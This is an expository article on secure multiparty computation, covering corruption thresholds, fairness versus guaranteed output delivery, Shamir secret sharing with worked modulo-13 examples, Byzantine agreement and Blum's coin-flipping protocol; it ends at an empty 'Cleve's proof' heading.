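# Corruption thresholds and the impossibility of fairness in secure multiparty computation

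## What a secure joint computation promises, and to whom

Secure multiparty computation is the branch of cryptography that studies how parties who distrust one another can compute something together. A party can be a person, an organisation or a machine. Each party holds private data, and all of them want a result that depends on everyone's data. They exchange messages according to an agreed procedure, called the protocol, until each can work out the result. Andrew Yao opened the field in the 1980s, and Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson soon extended it to any number of parties. What a protocol can guarantee depends on how many parties cheat and how. In a plural auditing scheme, several auditors share the oversight of AI developers so that nobody has to trust any single auditor. Some of the auditors may collude, so what the scheme can guarantee also depends on how many cheat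 and how.

Suppose five companies want to know how much a certain kind of cyberattack has cost them in total, but none will show its losses to the others. They could send their figures to an outside firm to add up, but thieves could break into that firm, or its staff could disclose the data by accident. Companies often refused to join such schemes for these reasons, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. Researchers at MIT built a system called SCRAM to address this problem. It takes in encrypted figures, computes on them without decrypting them, and returns an encrypted result that each participant must unlock. The participants learned which security failures had cost them most, and MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments* puts the total losses from each of the top three above $1 million. AI developers have a similar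 problem with security incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests work on methods, including aggregation, for sharing incident details without exposing proprietary model information.

### The imagined trusted party

An accountant whom nobody could bribe, hack or pressure would give the five companies what they want. Each company would privately give the accountant its figure, and the accountant would add the figures and tell each company the total. Cryptographers define security by comparison with this imaginary trusted party. A real protocol without the accountant counts as secure if an adversary who controls some of the companies can do no more harm than the same adversary could with the accountant in place.

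Goldwasser and Lindell (2005), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement*, list the properties that the accountant secures all at once:

- Privacy: no party learns more than its prescribed output. It fails if one company can work out a rival's losses from the messages.
- Correctness: any output that an honest party accepts is the right one. It fails if the figures add up to 50 million and the companies accept a total of 40 million.
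- Independence of inputs: corrupted parties choose their inputs without knowing those of the honest parties. It fails if a bidder in a sealed auction can always bid one dollar more than a rival whose bid it cannot read.
- Fairness: if the corrupted parties get the result, so do the honest ones. It fails if one company reads the total and the other four get nothing.
- Guaranteed output delivery: the corrupted parties cannot stop the honest ones from getting the result. It fails if one company can disconnect and leave everyone without a total.

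A protocol with all of these properties has full security. (Fairness in this sense has nothing to do with the fair treatment of social groups.)

Checking the properties one at a time can miss an attack, as Canetti (2000) shows with a small example in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*. Two parties, A and B, each hold one bit and want the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. A sends its bit to B, and B announces the result. This reveals nothing that should stay secret, since each party could work out the other's bit from its own bit and the result. The result is also correct for the bit that B claims to have used. But B can choose the result by waiting for A's bit before deciding which bit to claim. If B wants a 1, it claims the opposite of A's bit.

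Canetti's definition therefore rolls everything into one comparison. Let π be the protocol, f the function and x the list of inputs. Run π against an adversary A and record the outputs of all the honest parties together with whatever the adversary has gathered; call this random record REAL(π, A, x). Now take the ideal process, in which an adversary S can only choose what the corrupted parties hand to the trusted party and read what they get back, and call its record IDEAL(f, S, x). The protocol is secure if for every A there is an S such that, for every x,

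REAL(π, A, x) ≈ IDEAL(f, S, x).

The sign ≈ can mean three things. The two distributions may be identical. Their statistical distance (half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability) may become negligible as the security parameter, roughly the key length, grows. Or the distributions may be indistinguishable to any efficient algorithm, in which case security depends on the limits of the adversary's computing power.

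The exclusive-or protocol fails this test. In the real run, a cheating B can make A's output 1 whatever A's bit is. In the ideal process, B must submit its bit before it learns anything. If it submits a 1 with probability p, the result is 1 with probability p when A holds a 0, and with probability 1 − p when A holds a 1. No p makes both probabilities 1, so no S can match what B does in the real run.

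The comparison also shows what a protocol cannot be expected to do. Goldwasser and Lindell note that no protocol can prevent a cheating party from refusing to take part, quitting before the end, or entering a false input. A company that reports half its true losses could have told the accountant the same lie, so the definition does not count this as a breach of security. The definition also does not protect a secret that the result reveals. If four of the five companies pool their figures and subtract them from the total, they learn the fifth company's losses exactly, as they would with a perfect accountant. Before choosing a protocol, the five companies have to decide whether the total is safe to share among themselves.

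### Who cheats, how, and how many

A corrupted party is one that the adversary controls. The theory assumes that a single adversary coordinates all the corrupted parties, which is the worst case for the honest ones. The guarantees cover only the honest parties. In Canetti's formal model, a corrupted party's output is just a symbol marking it as corrupted.

Corrupted parties come in three kinds. Semi-honest parties follow the protocol but pool everything they see and try to learn more from it than they should. Fail-stop parties do the same and may also quit early. Malicious parties may do anything: send false messages, send different messages to different parties, or stop responding at any moment. A guarantee against malicious parties also covers the other two kinds. Cryptographers also distinguish an adversary who must choose which parties to corrupt before the run from one who chooses during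 the run, based on what it has learned so far. The second kind of adversary better describes a hacker or a briber, and Canetti treats security against the first as considerably weaker.

The corruption threshold of a protocol with n parties, written t of n, is the largest number t of parties that may be corrupted while a stated guarantee still holds, whichever t parties they are. One protocol can have different thresholds for different guarantees. For example, if all five companies must help to unlock the total, the protocol may keep a company's figure private (apart from what the total reveals) even if the other four collude, but any single company can stop the total from appearing. The threshold is then 4 of 5 for privacy and 0 of 5 for guaranteed output delivery. The most important dividing line is one half. If fewer than half of the parties are corrupted (t < n/2), there is an honest majority,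 which for five companies means at most two are corrupted; otherwise there is a dishonest majority.

Protocols run in rounds, each a single exchange of messages. In principle, all parties send their messages simultaneously. Real networks seldom enforce this, so Canetti's model lets the adversary read the honest parties' messages to corrupted parties before deciding what the corrupted parties will send in that round. Cryptographers call such an adversary rushing. In the unlocking example, suppose that each company sends its piece of the key to all the others in the final round. A rushing company can collect the other four pieces, add its own to get the total, and send nothing.

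Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that a joint coin toss cannot be made fair without an honest majority. Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues point out in *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (2006) that this result depends crucially on rushing, which gives the adversary this small head start. If the network could force truly simultaneous messages, the task would be trivial, since each party could send a random bit and all could take the exclusive-or of the bits.

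What the parties can achieve also depends on whether they have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that every honest party receives the same message, even if the sender is corrupted. Over ordinary point-to-point lines, a malicious company can tell one partner that it is ready and another that it is not, and neither partner can prove to the rest what it heard.

### Fair, yet any party can block it

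Guaranteed output delivery implies fairness, because if the honest parties always get the result, the corrupted parties can never be the only ones who have it. Researchers had typically treated the two properties as the same until Cohen and Lindell, in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (2014), asked whether fairness also implies guaranteed output delivery.

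Their simple construction shows that a protocol can be fair without guaranteeing output delivery. It adds a step before any protocol with guaranteed output delivery, in which every party broadcasts the message OK. If any party does not, all stop without a result. Otherwise, they run the original protocol. This is fair, because a party can stop the run only before anyone has learned anything. But delivery is no longer guaranteed, because any party can stop the run by keeping silent. Each of the five companies could therefore block the total, but would have to decide whether to do so before seeing it.

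A harder question is whether some functions can be computed fairly but not with guaranteed output delivery. With two parties, the answer is no. If the other party quits a fair protocol, the honest party knows who quit and that the quitter learned nothing, so it can substitute a default input and compute the result alone. With more parties this doesn't work, because the honest parties may not know whose input to replace. In an election, for example, replacing an honest party's input with a default would discard a valid vote.

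Cohen and Lindell show that, given a broadcast channel and standard cryptographic assumptions, parties who can compute a function fairly can also compute it with guaranteed output delivery. Each party attaches to its messages a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it followed the protocol and reveals nothing else. If a proof fails, the honest parties note the culprit but finish the run, because a corrupted party may already have the result and halting then would be unfair. They keep the result if the run yields one. Otherwise, fairness ensures that the adversary has learned nothing from the run, so they expel the culprit, have a remaining party play the culprit's part with a default input, and start again. Each failed run removes one corrupted party, so t + 1 runs are enough.

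This equivalence concerns what the parties could compute with a suitable protocol, and it does not improve the protocol they already have. Even with a broadcast channel, the version with the OK step is still open to a veto unless the parties add a rule for expelling whoever is silent. Against fail-stop parties, the same loop works without proofs or a broadcast channel, because a party that can only fall silent cannot frame an honest one.

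Without a broadcast channel, and with malicious parties, some functions can be computed fairly but not with guaranteed output delivery. Cohen and Lindell's example is the majority vote of three bits, which three parties can compute fairly however many of them are corrupted. If they could also compute it with guaranteed output delivery over point-to-point lines, they could use it to build a broadcast channel. The sender would pass its bit to the two receivers, all three would enter that bit into the majority vote, and the receivers would adopt the outcome. If the sender is honest and one receiver is corrupted, two of the three votes carry the sender's bit, so the honest receiver gets it right. If the sender is corrupted and has sent the receivers different bits, both still adopt the same outcome. But a classic result of distributed computing shows that broadcast with guaranteed delivery is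 impossible over such lines once a third or more of the parties are corrupted, so the supposed protocol cannot exist. The same argument rules out guaranteed output delivery for 110 of the 256 possible yes-or-no functions of three bits.

Some functions can still be computed fairly. One is the logical OR of everyone's bits, which is 1 if any party enters a 1. If a fair protocol for OR stops early, the honest parties can output 1. The adversary gains nothing from this, because any corrupted party could have forced the same output by entering a 1.

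For organisations that know one another, the gap between the two properties is probably narrower than the theory suggests. Goldwasser and Lindell note that parties can imitate a broadcast channel, however many of them are corrupted, if they have already set up digital signature keys in a phase they all trust. Five companies with a contract can usually arrange that. The imitation can fail, however, when many runs happen in parallel and the messages do not carry a unique label for each run.

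### Security with abort

With a dishonest majority, some functions cannot be computed with full security, so cryptographers compare protocols with an accountant who guarantees less. This accountant computes the total correctly and keeps every company's figure secret, but gives the total to the corrupted companies first. The adversary then decides whether the honest companies also receive it or get only a symbol that means "aborted". A protocol that does no worse than this has security with abort. It still guarantees privacy, correctness and independence of inputs, and under standard cryptographic assumptions it can do so even when only one party is honest.

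Goldwasser and Lindell distinguish several grades of this weaker guarantee. In one, the parties name a particular party in advance, and the run is fair as long as that party is honest. If it is corrupted, the adversary can read the result and withhold it from the others. This grade suits a group that trusts one member somewhat more than the rest, or can guard that member's machines better. The grades also differ in whether the honest parties must all abort together. If they need not, the adversary can let some of them have the result and deny it to others, and a company that has the total may not know that another company doesn't.

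How serious the loss is depends on the task. Ishai and colleagues consider the guarantee essentially useless for a system with many parties, and give the example of an election that any single voter can disrupt. Cohen and Lindell mention online card games, where a player dealt a bad hand can end the game.

Correctness also does not stop an adversary from biasing which results the others see when a computation is repeated. Suppose the five companies compute their total every quarter, and one of them lets the result through only when it is low. Each total the others receive is correct, but the average of those totals over ten years will be too low because the adversary has chosen which quarters they see.

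## How secret sharing sets the number of colluders a protocol can bear

Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of them recovers the secret and fewer reveal nothing. If any four shares recover the key to the total, one company can't keep the total from the other four by withholding its share. The classic protocols for an honest majority compute on shares, and the arithmetic of shares explains why their thresholds lie at a third and a half of the parties.

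In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. For every group of five, there must be a lock that the group cannot open but each of the other six scientists can. This takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas Shamir's scheme gives each scientist a single number.

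### Splitting the number 7

The scheme relies on a fact from school algebra. Two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general k points fix a polynomial of degree k − 1. Suppose that a company wants to split the number 7 into five shares so that any three recover it. The company, called the dealer in this role, picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and forms the polynomial

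q(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x².

The secret is q(0), and company i receives q(i) as its share. All arithmetic is modulo 13, meaning we keep only the remainder after dividing by 13.

| Company | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q(x) in ordinary arithmetic | 15 | 33 | 61 | 99 | 147 |
| Share (remainder modulo 13) | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Any three companies can now recover the secret. For companies 1, 2 and 3 the formula is

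q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 6 − 21 + 9 = −6,

and −6 is 7 modulo 13. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which companies take part, so everyone can work them out in advance. For companies 1, 3 and 5 they are 10, 2 and 2, which gives 20 + 18 + 8 = 46, again 7 modulo 13.

Two companies learn nothing about the secret from their shares, however much computing power they have. If companies 1 and 2 put their shares into the first formula, they find that the secret is q(3) − 2, where q(3) is company 3's share. Each of the 13 possible values of q(3) gives a different secret, and all 13 are equally likely because the dealer chose the coefficients at random.

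The secrecy depends on using remainders. In ordinary whole numbers, company 2 would hold 7 + 6 + 20 = 33. The last two terms are even whatever coefficients the dealer picks, so company 2 could tell from its share alone that the secret was odd. Taking remainders modulo a prime larger than both the secret and the number of parties removes all such clues.

If companies 3, 4 and 5 withhold their shares, companies 1 and 2 can never recover the secret. In general, when k of n shares recover the secret, k colluders can read it and n − k + 1 can block its recovery. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes the secret harder to steal but its recovery easier to block. With five companies and k = 5, reading the secret takes all five, but any one of them can block recovery. With k = 3, it takes three companies to do either.

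The threshold of one half comes from requiring that colluders can neither read the secret nor block its reconstruction. If t colluders must not be able to read the secret, k must be at least t + 1. If they must not be able to block its reconstruction, the other n − t parties must hold at least k shares. Together these conditions give n ≥ 2t + 1, or t < n/2. Beaver (1990) remarks in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* that even sharing a secret becomes impossible once the faulty parties are a majority. An honest majority can also overcome a rushing company that withholds its share, because with k = 3 the other four companies can reconstruct the secret without it.

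A dealer can also give some parties more than one share. In Shamir's example, any three executives can sign a company's cheques together, but the president holds three shares and can sign alone. Security therefore depends on which parties collude as well as how many.

### Computing without opening the shares

Storing a secret is only half of the task, because the companies want a result that depends on secrets they never reveal. Suppose that 7 is company 1's loss in millions of dollars, and that company 2 lost 4. Company 2 shares its figure with the polynomial 4 + x + 2x², which gives the shares 7, 1, 12, 1 and 7. Each company then adds the two shares it holds:

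| Company | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 7 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Share of 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Sum modulo 13 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 11 |

The sums are shares of 7 + 4. Companies 1, 2 and 3 get 27 − 24 + 8 = 11 from the first formula. This works because the sum of two polynomials of degree 2 has degree 2 again, and its value at 0 is the sum of the secrets. To compute the total of all five losses, each company shares its own figure, adds up the five shares it holds, and announces the sum. (A real run would use a prime larger than any possible total.)

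Parties can add secrets, or multiply them by public numbers, without exchanging any messages between sharing the inputs and opening the result. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) shows that such calculations can stay private against up to n − 1 semi-honest parties. Five companies that cared only about privacy could therefore use polynomials of degree 4 and be safe from four colluders.

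Most functions also require the parties to multiply secrets by each other, and multiplication is where privacy runs into the limit of one half. If each company multiplies its two shares, the products are 1, 7, 4, 8 and 2. They lie on the product of the two polynomials, which modulo 13 is

2 + 6x + 11x² + 11x³ + 10x⁴.

Its value at 0 is 2, the remainder of 7 × 4 = 28, as it should be. But the degree has doubled from 2 to 4, so three shares no longer suffice. The three-company formula gives 3 − 21 + 4 = −14, which is 12 and wrong. All five products together give the right answer:

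5 × 1 − 10 × 7 + 10 × 4 − 5 × 8 + 2 = −63,

which is 2 modulo 13. To keep a secret from t colluders, the polynomials must have degree t. Their product has degree 2t and takes 2t + 1 points to fix, and there are only n parties to hold them. So 2t must be less than n.

A second multiplication would double the degree again, so the companies reduce it after each one. Ben-Or and colleagues do this in two steps. The first step randomizes the product polynomial. A product of two polynomials can be factored and a random polynomial usually cannot, so the product might otherwise leak something about the secrets. Each company picks a random polynomial of degree 4 whose value at 0 is 0 and distributes its values among the companies. Each company then adds the values it receives to its own product, which leaves the secret unchanged but changes the other coefficients.

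In the second step, the companies drop every term above x². Without the added randomness, the polynomial in the example would become 2 + 6x + 11x². No company sees the polynomial. Each new share is a weighted sum of the five old shares, with weights that everyone knows. The companies therefore compute it the way they compute a total, and they reveal each sum only to the company that will hold it.

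A better method than polynomials would not get past one half, unless privacy rests on the colluders' limited computing power. Ben-Or and colleagues reduce the question to two parties who each hold a bit and want its logical OR, and they leave the proof to the reader. One short version goes as follows. Let P(T | a, b) be the probability that the two parties exchange the messages T when their bits are a and b. Each party chooses its messages from its own bit, its own random choices and the messages so far. The probability is therefore a product of one factor that depends on a and another that depends on b, and so

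P(T | 0, 0) × P(T | 1, 1) = P(T | 0, 1) × P(T | 1, 0).

A party with a 1 already knows that the result is 1, so it must learn nothing about the other bit from the messages. Both probabilities on the right must therefore equal P(T | 1, 1), and so must P(T | 0, 0). A party with a 0 then sees the same messages equally often whether the other party has a 0 or a 1, so it cannot work out the result. The same holds for any even number of parties if each half colludes, because the two halves behave like two parties.

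Cryptography can avoid this limit because it requires only that no feasible computation can tell the messages apart, not that they be identically distributed.

### When the shares may be false

So far every company has reported its share truthfully. A single false share can change the recovered secret. Asharov (2014) points out in *Foundations of Secure Computation* that the other parties cannot tell that the share is false. Suppose company 1 reports 11 instead of 2. Companies 1, 2 and 3 then compute 33 − 21 + 9 = 21, which is 8 modulo 13. Company 1 has raised the recovered secret by 1 without knowing what the secret was.

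The companies can correct a false share by using more shares than the minimum. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points. If all five companies report and one of them lies, the true polynomial passes through four of the five reported shares. Any other polynomial of degree 2 passes through at most three, because it can match only two true shares and the false one. The companies can therefore find the true polynomial and see who lied.

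Two liars can defeat this check. Suppose companies 4 and 5 collude. Each adds to its share the value of 3(x − 1)(x − 2) at its own position, which modulo 13 is 5 for company 4 and 10 for company 5. The reported shares become 2, 7, 9, 0 and 1. Four of these lie on the polynomial 7x + 8x², which gives a secret of 0, so the honest company 3 looks like the only liar. Companies 4 and 5 could do this without knowing anyone else's share, because the polynomial they added is zero at positions 1 and 2.

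In general, n shares of a polynomial of degree t allow the parties to correct up to (n − t − 1)/2 false ones. This is a standard result about error-correcting codes, which engineers use to repair damaged data. For the parties to correct t false shares, (n − t − 1)/2 must be at least t, and this gives

n ≥ 3t + 1.

Five parties can therefore withstand one liar, and withstanding two takes seven.

The dealer may also cheat by handing out shares that don't lie on any polynomial of degree t, so that different groups recover different secrets. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In the version by Ben-Or and colleagues, the dealer embeds its polynomial in a two-variable polynomial S(x, y) and sends company i both S(x, i) and S(i, y). Companies i and j can then check their shares against each other, because both can compute S(i, j) and S(j, i). If their values differ, they complain publicly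 and the dealer must publish the disputed values. If more than t companies still object, the dealer is disqualified and the others use a default input for it.

Ben-Or and colleagues extended these checks to every multiplication, which gave full security for any function when t < n/3, with no chance of error and no limit on the adversary's computing power. Their 1988 paper omitted several proofs. Asharov and Lindell gave the first full proof in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (2011), which added a piece for multiplication that seemed necessary when t is between n/4 and n/3. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently reached the same threshold in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, also in 1988. Their protocol makes parties prove their honesty by opening randomly chosen test cases, which leaves a tiny chance that cheating goes undetected.

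### Recognising a false share instead of correcting it

Ben-Or and colleagues also state that no error-free protocol can raise the threshold above one third, even with a broadcast channel. Many researchers therefore expected that tolerating more liars would require cryptographic assumptions. In 1989, Rabin and Ben-Or's *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* showed that a broadcast channel and a tiny chance of error are enough to raise the threshold to one half.

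Their idea is to attach a check to each share. Let the dealer give company 3 its share s = 9 together with a random number y = 6. The dealer also picks a random b other than 0, say 4, computes

c = s + by = 9 + 24 = 33,

which is 7 modulo 13, and gives b and c to company 1. When company 3 later reports its share, it must also report y, and company 1 checks that s + by equals c. Company 1 learns nothing about the share in advance, because every value of s fits its numbers with some y. To pass off a 10 as its share, company 3 would need a different y, and the right one depends on b, which it does not know. It has one chance in 12. With a prime of 100 digits for the checks, the chance is negligible.

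A dishonest dealer could make an honest company look like a liar by handing out checks that fail. The dealer therefore has to produce many checks for each share, and the company that holds the share picks half of them at random for the other side to reveal. The other side will later accept the share if any one of the remaining checks works. This cheating succeeds only if the dealer made exactly half of the checks good and the company picked all the good ones. With 40 checks, the chance is about one in 138 billion.

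Honest parties can now recognise and discard false shares, so they need only t + 1 true ones to reconstruct a secret. The n − t honest parties hold enough true shares if n − t ≥ t + 1, which means that a majority must be honest. Beaver found another way to multiply shared secrets with the same threshold. Each party shares the product of its own shares and proves that the product is correct. A party that fails is removed once t + 1 parties have publicly accused it, a number that t colluders cannot reach without an honest party. The remaining parties continue with a limit of t − 1 colluders.

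According to the abstract of *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority*, a building block of Rabin and Ben-Or's earlier protocols is not secure against an adversary who chooses whom to corrupt during the run. The paper gives new protocols that are secure against such an adversary, so the threshold of one half still holds.

### Why agreement stops at a third

These protocols depend on public accusations, so all honest parties must hear the same accusation. Over point-to-point lines, this requires a protocol for Byzantine agreement. Every party starts with a bit, and all honest parties must finish with the same bit. If they all started with the same bit, they must finish with that one. Chaum and colleagues credit Lamport, Shostak and Pease with proving that this is possible only when more than two thirds of the parties are reliable.

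The difficulty is again that no party can prove what another party told it. A thought experiment with three parties shows that more rounds of messages do not help.

Suppose A, B and C had a protocol that worked despite one traitor. We could then build two copies of each party's machine and connect the six in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′ and back to A. The first three start with 0 and the other three with 1. Each machine is connected to one copy of each of the other two parties, so it cannot detect that it is in a ring of six rather than a network of three.

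- B and C both start with 0. What they see is what they would see in an ordinary run with A as a traitor who simulates the other four machines. They must therefore finish with 0.
- A′ and B′ both start with 1. To them it looks as if C were the traitor, and they must finish with 1.
- C and A′ are also neighbours. To them it looks as if B were the traitor, and they must finish with the same bit as each other.

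But C finishes with 0 and A′ with 1, so the protocol cannot exist. Randomizing the protocol does not help, because at least one of the three requirements would still fail with a probability of at least a third. The argument also applies to larger groups, since each of the three parties could run a third of the machines. Nor can three parties build a broadcast channel from such lines alone, because they could then reach agreement by broadcasting their bits and adopting the majority.

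The traitor's simulation fails if the parties exchanged digital signature keys beforehand, because the traitor cannot forge honest parties' signatures. Companies that set up keys in a trusted phase can therefore imitate a broadcast channel.

### The thresholds side by side

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had reached the one-half corruption threshold before the others, under cryptographic assumptions. Asharov credits them with showing that any function can be computed with full security given an honest majority and a broadcast channel, and that security with abort is possible with any number of corrupted parties.

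In the table, "private lines" are connections on which nobody else can read or change a message. The last two columns give the largest number of corrupted parties a protocol can tolerate among five parties and among ten.

| Corrupted parties | Limit | Guarantee | What it assumes | Source | Of 5 | Of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | t < n/2 | Privacy, no error | Private lines | Ben-Or and colleagues | 2 | 4 |
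| Malicious | t < n/3 | Full security, no error | Private lines | Ben-Or and colleagues | 1 | 3 |
| Malicious | t < n/3 | Full security, tiny error | Private lines | Chaum and colleagues | 1 | 3 |
| Malicious | t < n/2 | Full security, tiny error | Private lines and broadcast | Rabin and Ben-Or; Beaver | 2 | 4 |
| Malicious | t < n/2 | Full security | Broadcast, and limits on the adversary's computing power | Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson | 2 | 4 |
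| Malicious | any t < n | Security with abort | Broadcast, and limits on the adversary's computing power | Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson | 4 | 9 |

The chance of error hardly matters to organisations, because they can make it as small as they like. The broadcast channel matters more. Three parties can withstand one malicious member with full security if they have set up keys, but not otherwise. Under an honest majority, an odd number of parties is also a better choice. Adding a sixth company would leave the threshold at two and give an attacker one more company to bribe or hack.

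### One colluder too many

The protection of an honest-majority protocol fails all at once when there are too many colluders. Two of the five companies learn nothing from pooling their shares, but three can read everything, because each company shared its input with a polynomial of degree 2. The three put their shares of company 4's loss into the recovery formula and get the figure itself, and they can do the same with company 5's. They send no unusual messages, so the honest companies cannot notice. If they kept their shares, they can do this years later, even if they did not plan it during the run.

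Three malicious colluders can also falsify the result. Under Beaver's rule, three accusations are enough to expel a party, so the rule protects an honest company from two false accusers but not from three. The colluders could accuse company 4 while the inputs are coming in, and the protocol would replace company 4's loss with the default value.

Rabin and Ben-Or point out a subtler way to exceed the threshold. The t corrupted parties can send all their shares to an honest party, which then holds t + 1 shares of every secret and can read them all. The standard definitions do not count this as a failure, because they protect honest parties only from corrupted ones, but a company may not want an honest rival to see its losses either. Rabin and Ben-Or propose designing for t + 1 colluders when t are expected, which requires n ≥ 2t + 3. Five companies would then be safe in this stronger sense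 against one corrupted member, compared with two under the standard definitions.

A protocol that is secure with abort has no such threshold past which privacy suddenly fails, but any single party can stop it. Some protocols combine two thresholds. For example, Chaum's protocol in *The Spymasters Double-Agent Problem* is unconditionally secure against a colluding minority and relies on cryptography against a colluding majority.

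### Refreshing the shares

Secrets that have to last for years are also vulnerable to gradual theft. A hacker who breaks into one company a year would have three shares after three years, even though no more than one company was ever compromised at a time. Shamir's paper already describes the remedy, which is for the parties to switch to a new polynomial with the same value at 0. Stolen shares can then be combined only if they all come from the same polynomial.

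The parties can do this without a dealer and without recovering the secret. Each picks a random polynomial of degree 2 whose value at 0 is 0 and sends every company its value. Each company adds everything it receives to its old share, then deletes the old share. Suppose that the random polynomials add up to 5x + x². The shares of 7 change as follows:

| Company | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
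| Old share | 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Added | 6 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| New share | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The new shares lie on 7 + 8x + 6x², and companies 1, 2 and 3 still recover the secret as 24 − 24 + 7 = 7. A hacker who stole the old shares of companies 1 and 2 and now steals the new share of company 3 gets 6 − 21 + 7 = −8, which is 5 modulo 13. This wrong answer doesn't narrow down the secret, because the hacker doesn't know what company 3 added to its old share. Even two old shares and two new ones leave all 13 possible secrets equally likely.

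Cryptographers call this proactive security. The threshold then applies to each period separately, so the adversary must corrupt more than t parties between one refresh and the next to learn the secret. If the companies refresh their shares every month, a hacker has a month to get into three of them. A party that the adversary controls during the refresh counts towards both periods, because the adversary sees both its old share and its new one.

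The companies must also remove the hacker from any compromised machine, or the hacker will collect the new shares as they arrive. They must delete the old shares too. Forgotten backups at three companies undo the protection, and so does an insider who keeps copies and changes sides later. Malicious parties could use the refresh to alter the secret by handing out a polynomial whose value at 0 is not 0, so the companies have to verify these polynomials as they would verify a dealer's. Refreshing does not protect against three companies that collude within the same month, and it cannot make a secret private again once someone has read it.

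## Why a coin toss cannot be fair without an honest majority

When three of the five companies may collude, the general protocols offer only security with abort. A better protocol cannot always fix this, because without an honest majority full security is impossible even for a task as simple as a coin toss, in which the parties have no inputs and only want to agree on a random bit.

With an honest majority the task is easy. Each of the five companies picks a random bit and splits it into shares, any three of which can recover it. Once every company has handed out its shares, they open all five bits and take the exclusive-or, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Two colluders can't read the other bits before choosing their own, and they can't hold back their own bits afterwards. If the colluders may be malicious, the companies also need verifiable secret sharing. Three colluders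 could read each honest company's bit as soon as that company had handed out its shares, then choose their own bits to get the result they want.

### Tossing a coin by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. If Alice tosses it and reports the result, Bob has only her word for it. If each names a bit and they take the exclusive-or, whoever speaks second decides the outcome. Blum's solution makes Alice fix her bit before she hears Bob's, without showing it to him:

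1. Alice picks a random bit a and sends Bob a commitment to it. This is a message that tells Bob nothing about a but that Alice can later open in only one way.
2. Bob picks a random bit b and sends it to Alice.
3. Alice opens the commitment, Bob checks it, and the result is the exclusive-or of a and b.

Blum built the commitment from square roots. Bob supplies a number n, the product of two 80-digit primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice picks a random x and sends Bob x² modulo n. This square has four roots modulo n, two with a Jacobi symbol of +1 and two with −1. Anyone can compute the symbol quickly from the root and n. Alice's bit is the symbol of her x.

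The protocol is easy to follow by hand with n = 21 = 3 × 7. Suppose Alice picks 2 and sends 4. The roots of 4 modulo 21 are 2, 5, 16 and 19. The symbol is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob sees only the 4, so he cannot tell which root Alice started from, however much computing power he has. To change her bit, Alice would have to find 5 or 16. But 5 − 2 = 3 is a factor of 21, and 16 − 2 = 14 shares the factor 7 with 21. Anyone who can find a root with the other symbol can therefore factor n. Blum assumed that nobody could factor a 160-digit n in reasonable time.

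### When Alice refuses to open

After Bob's reply, Alice knows the result and Bob does not. If she dislikes it, she can hang up. Beimel, Omri and Orlov, in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, work out what happens if Bob then tosses a coin on his own. Suppose that Alice wants a 1. Half the time the result is 1, so she opens the commitment and Bob outputs 1. The other half of the time she refuses, and Bob's own coin still comes up 1 half the time. Bob therefore outputs 1 with probability

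1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

which is a bias of 1/4. Bob has no such power over Alice. If he quits instead of replying, he has seen only the commitment, and the coin that Alice tosses on her own is fair.

Bob cannot do better by changing what he does when Alice hangs up. Suppose he outputs 1 with probability q whenever she refuses to open her commitment. Alice can then get a 1 with probability 1/2 + q/2, or a 0 with probability 1/2 + (1 − q)/2. The two biases, q/2 and (1 − q)/2, add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Restarting the toss would be worse, because Alice could keep hanging up until she got the result she wanted.

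In the divorce, a simple fix is to give Bob the car if Alice hangs up. She gains nothing by quitting because she is known to want the car. Alon and Omri note in *Almost-Optimally Fair Multiparty Coin-Tossing with Nearly Three-Quarters Malicious* that Blum's original task was of this weaker kind, in which each party is known to prefer a particular outcome. The rule fails if Bob is wrong about what Alice wants. If the car needs expensive repairs, she can make sure he gets it every time by hanging up. Blum also described a judge who could examine the signed messages and force the parties to finish, but that brings back a trusted third party for disputes.

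Bob could also output nothing if Alice quits. In *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Moran, Naor and Segev consider this a rather weak notion of fairness, though enough for some applications. Blum's protocol achieves it, since Alice can cancel a toss but cannot change its result. She can still cancel every toss that comes up 0, so every completed toss comes up 1. A party may also need a result when the other has done nothing wrong, as in Moran and colleagues' example of an adversary who controls the line between the parties and can cut it.

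They therefore require the honest party to output a bit whatever happens, which makes the problem hard. Each party must always have a bit ready to output in case the other goes silent. These two bits are independent at the start but must agree by the end. Along the way, one party's bit starts to predict the final result before the other's does, and that party can gain an advantage by quitting.

### Cleve's proof

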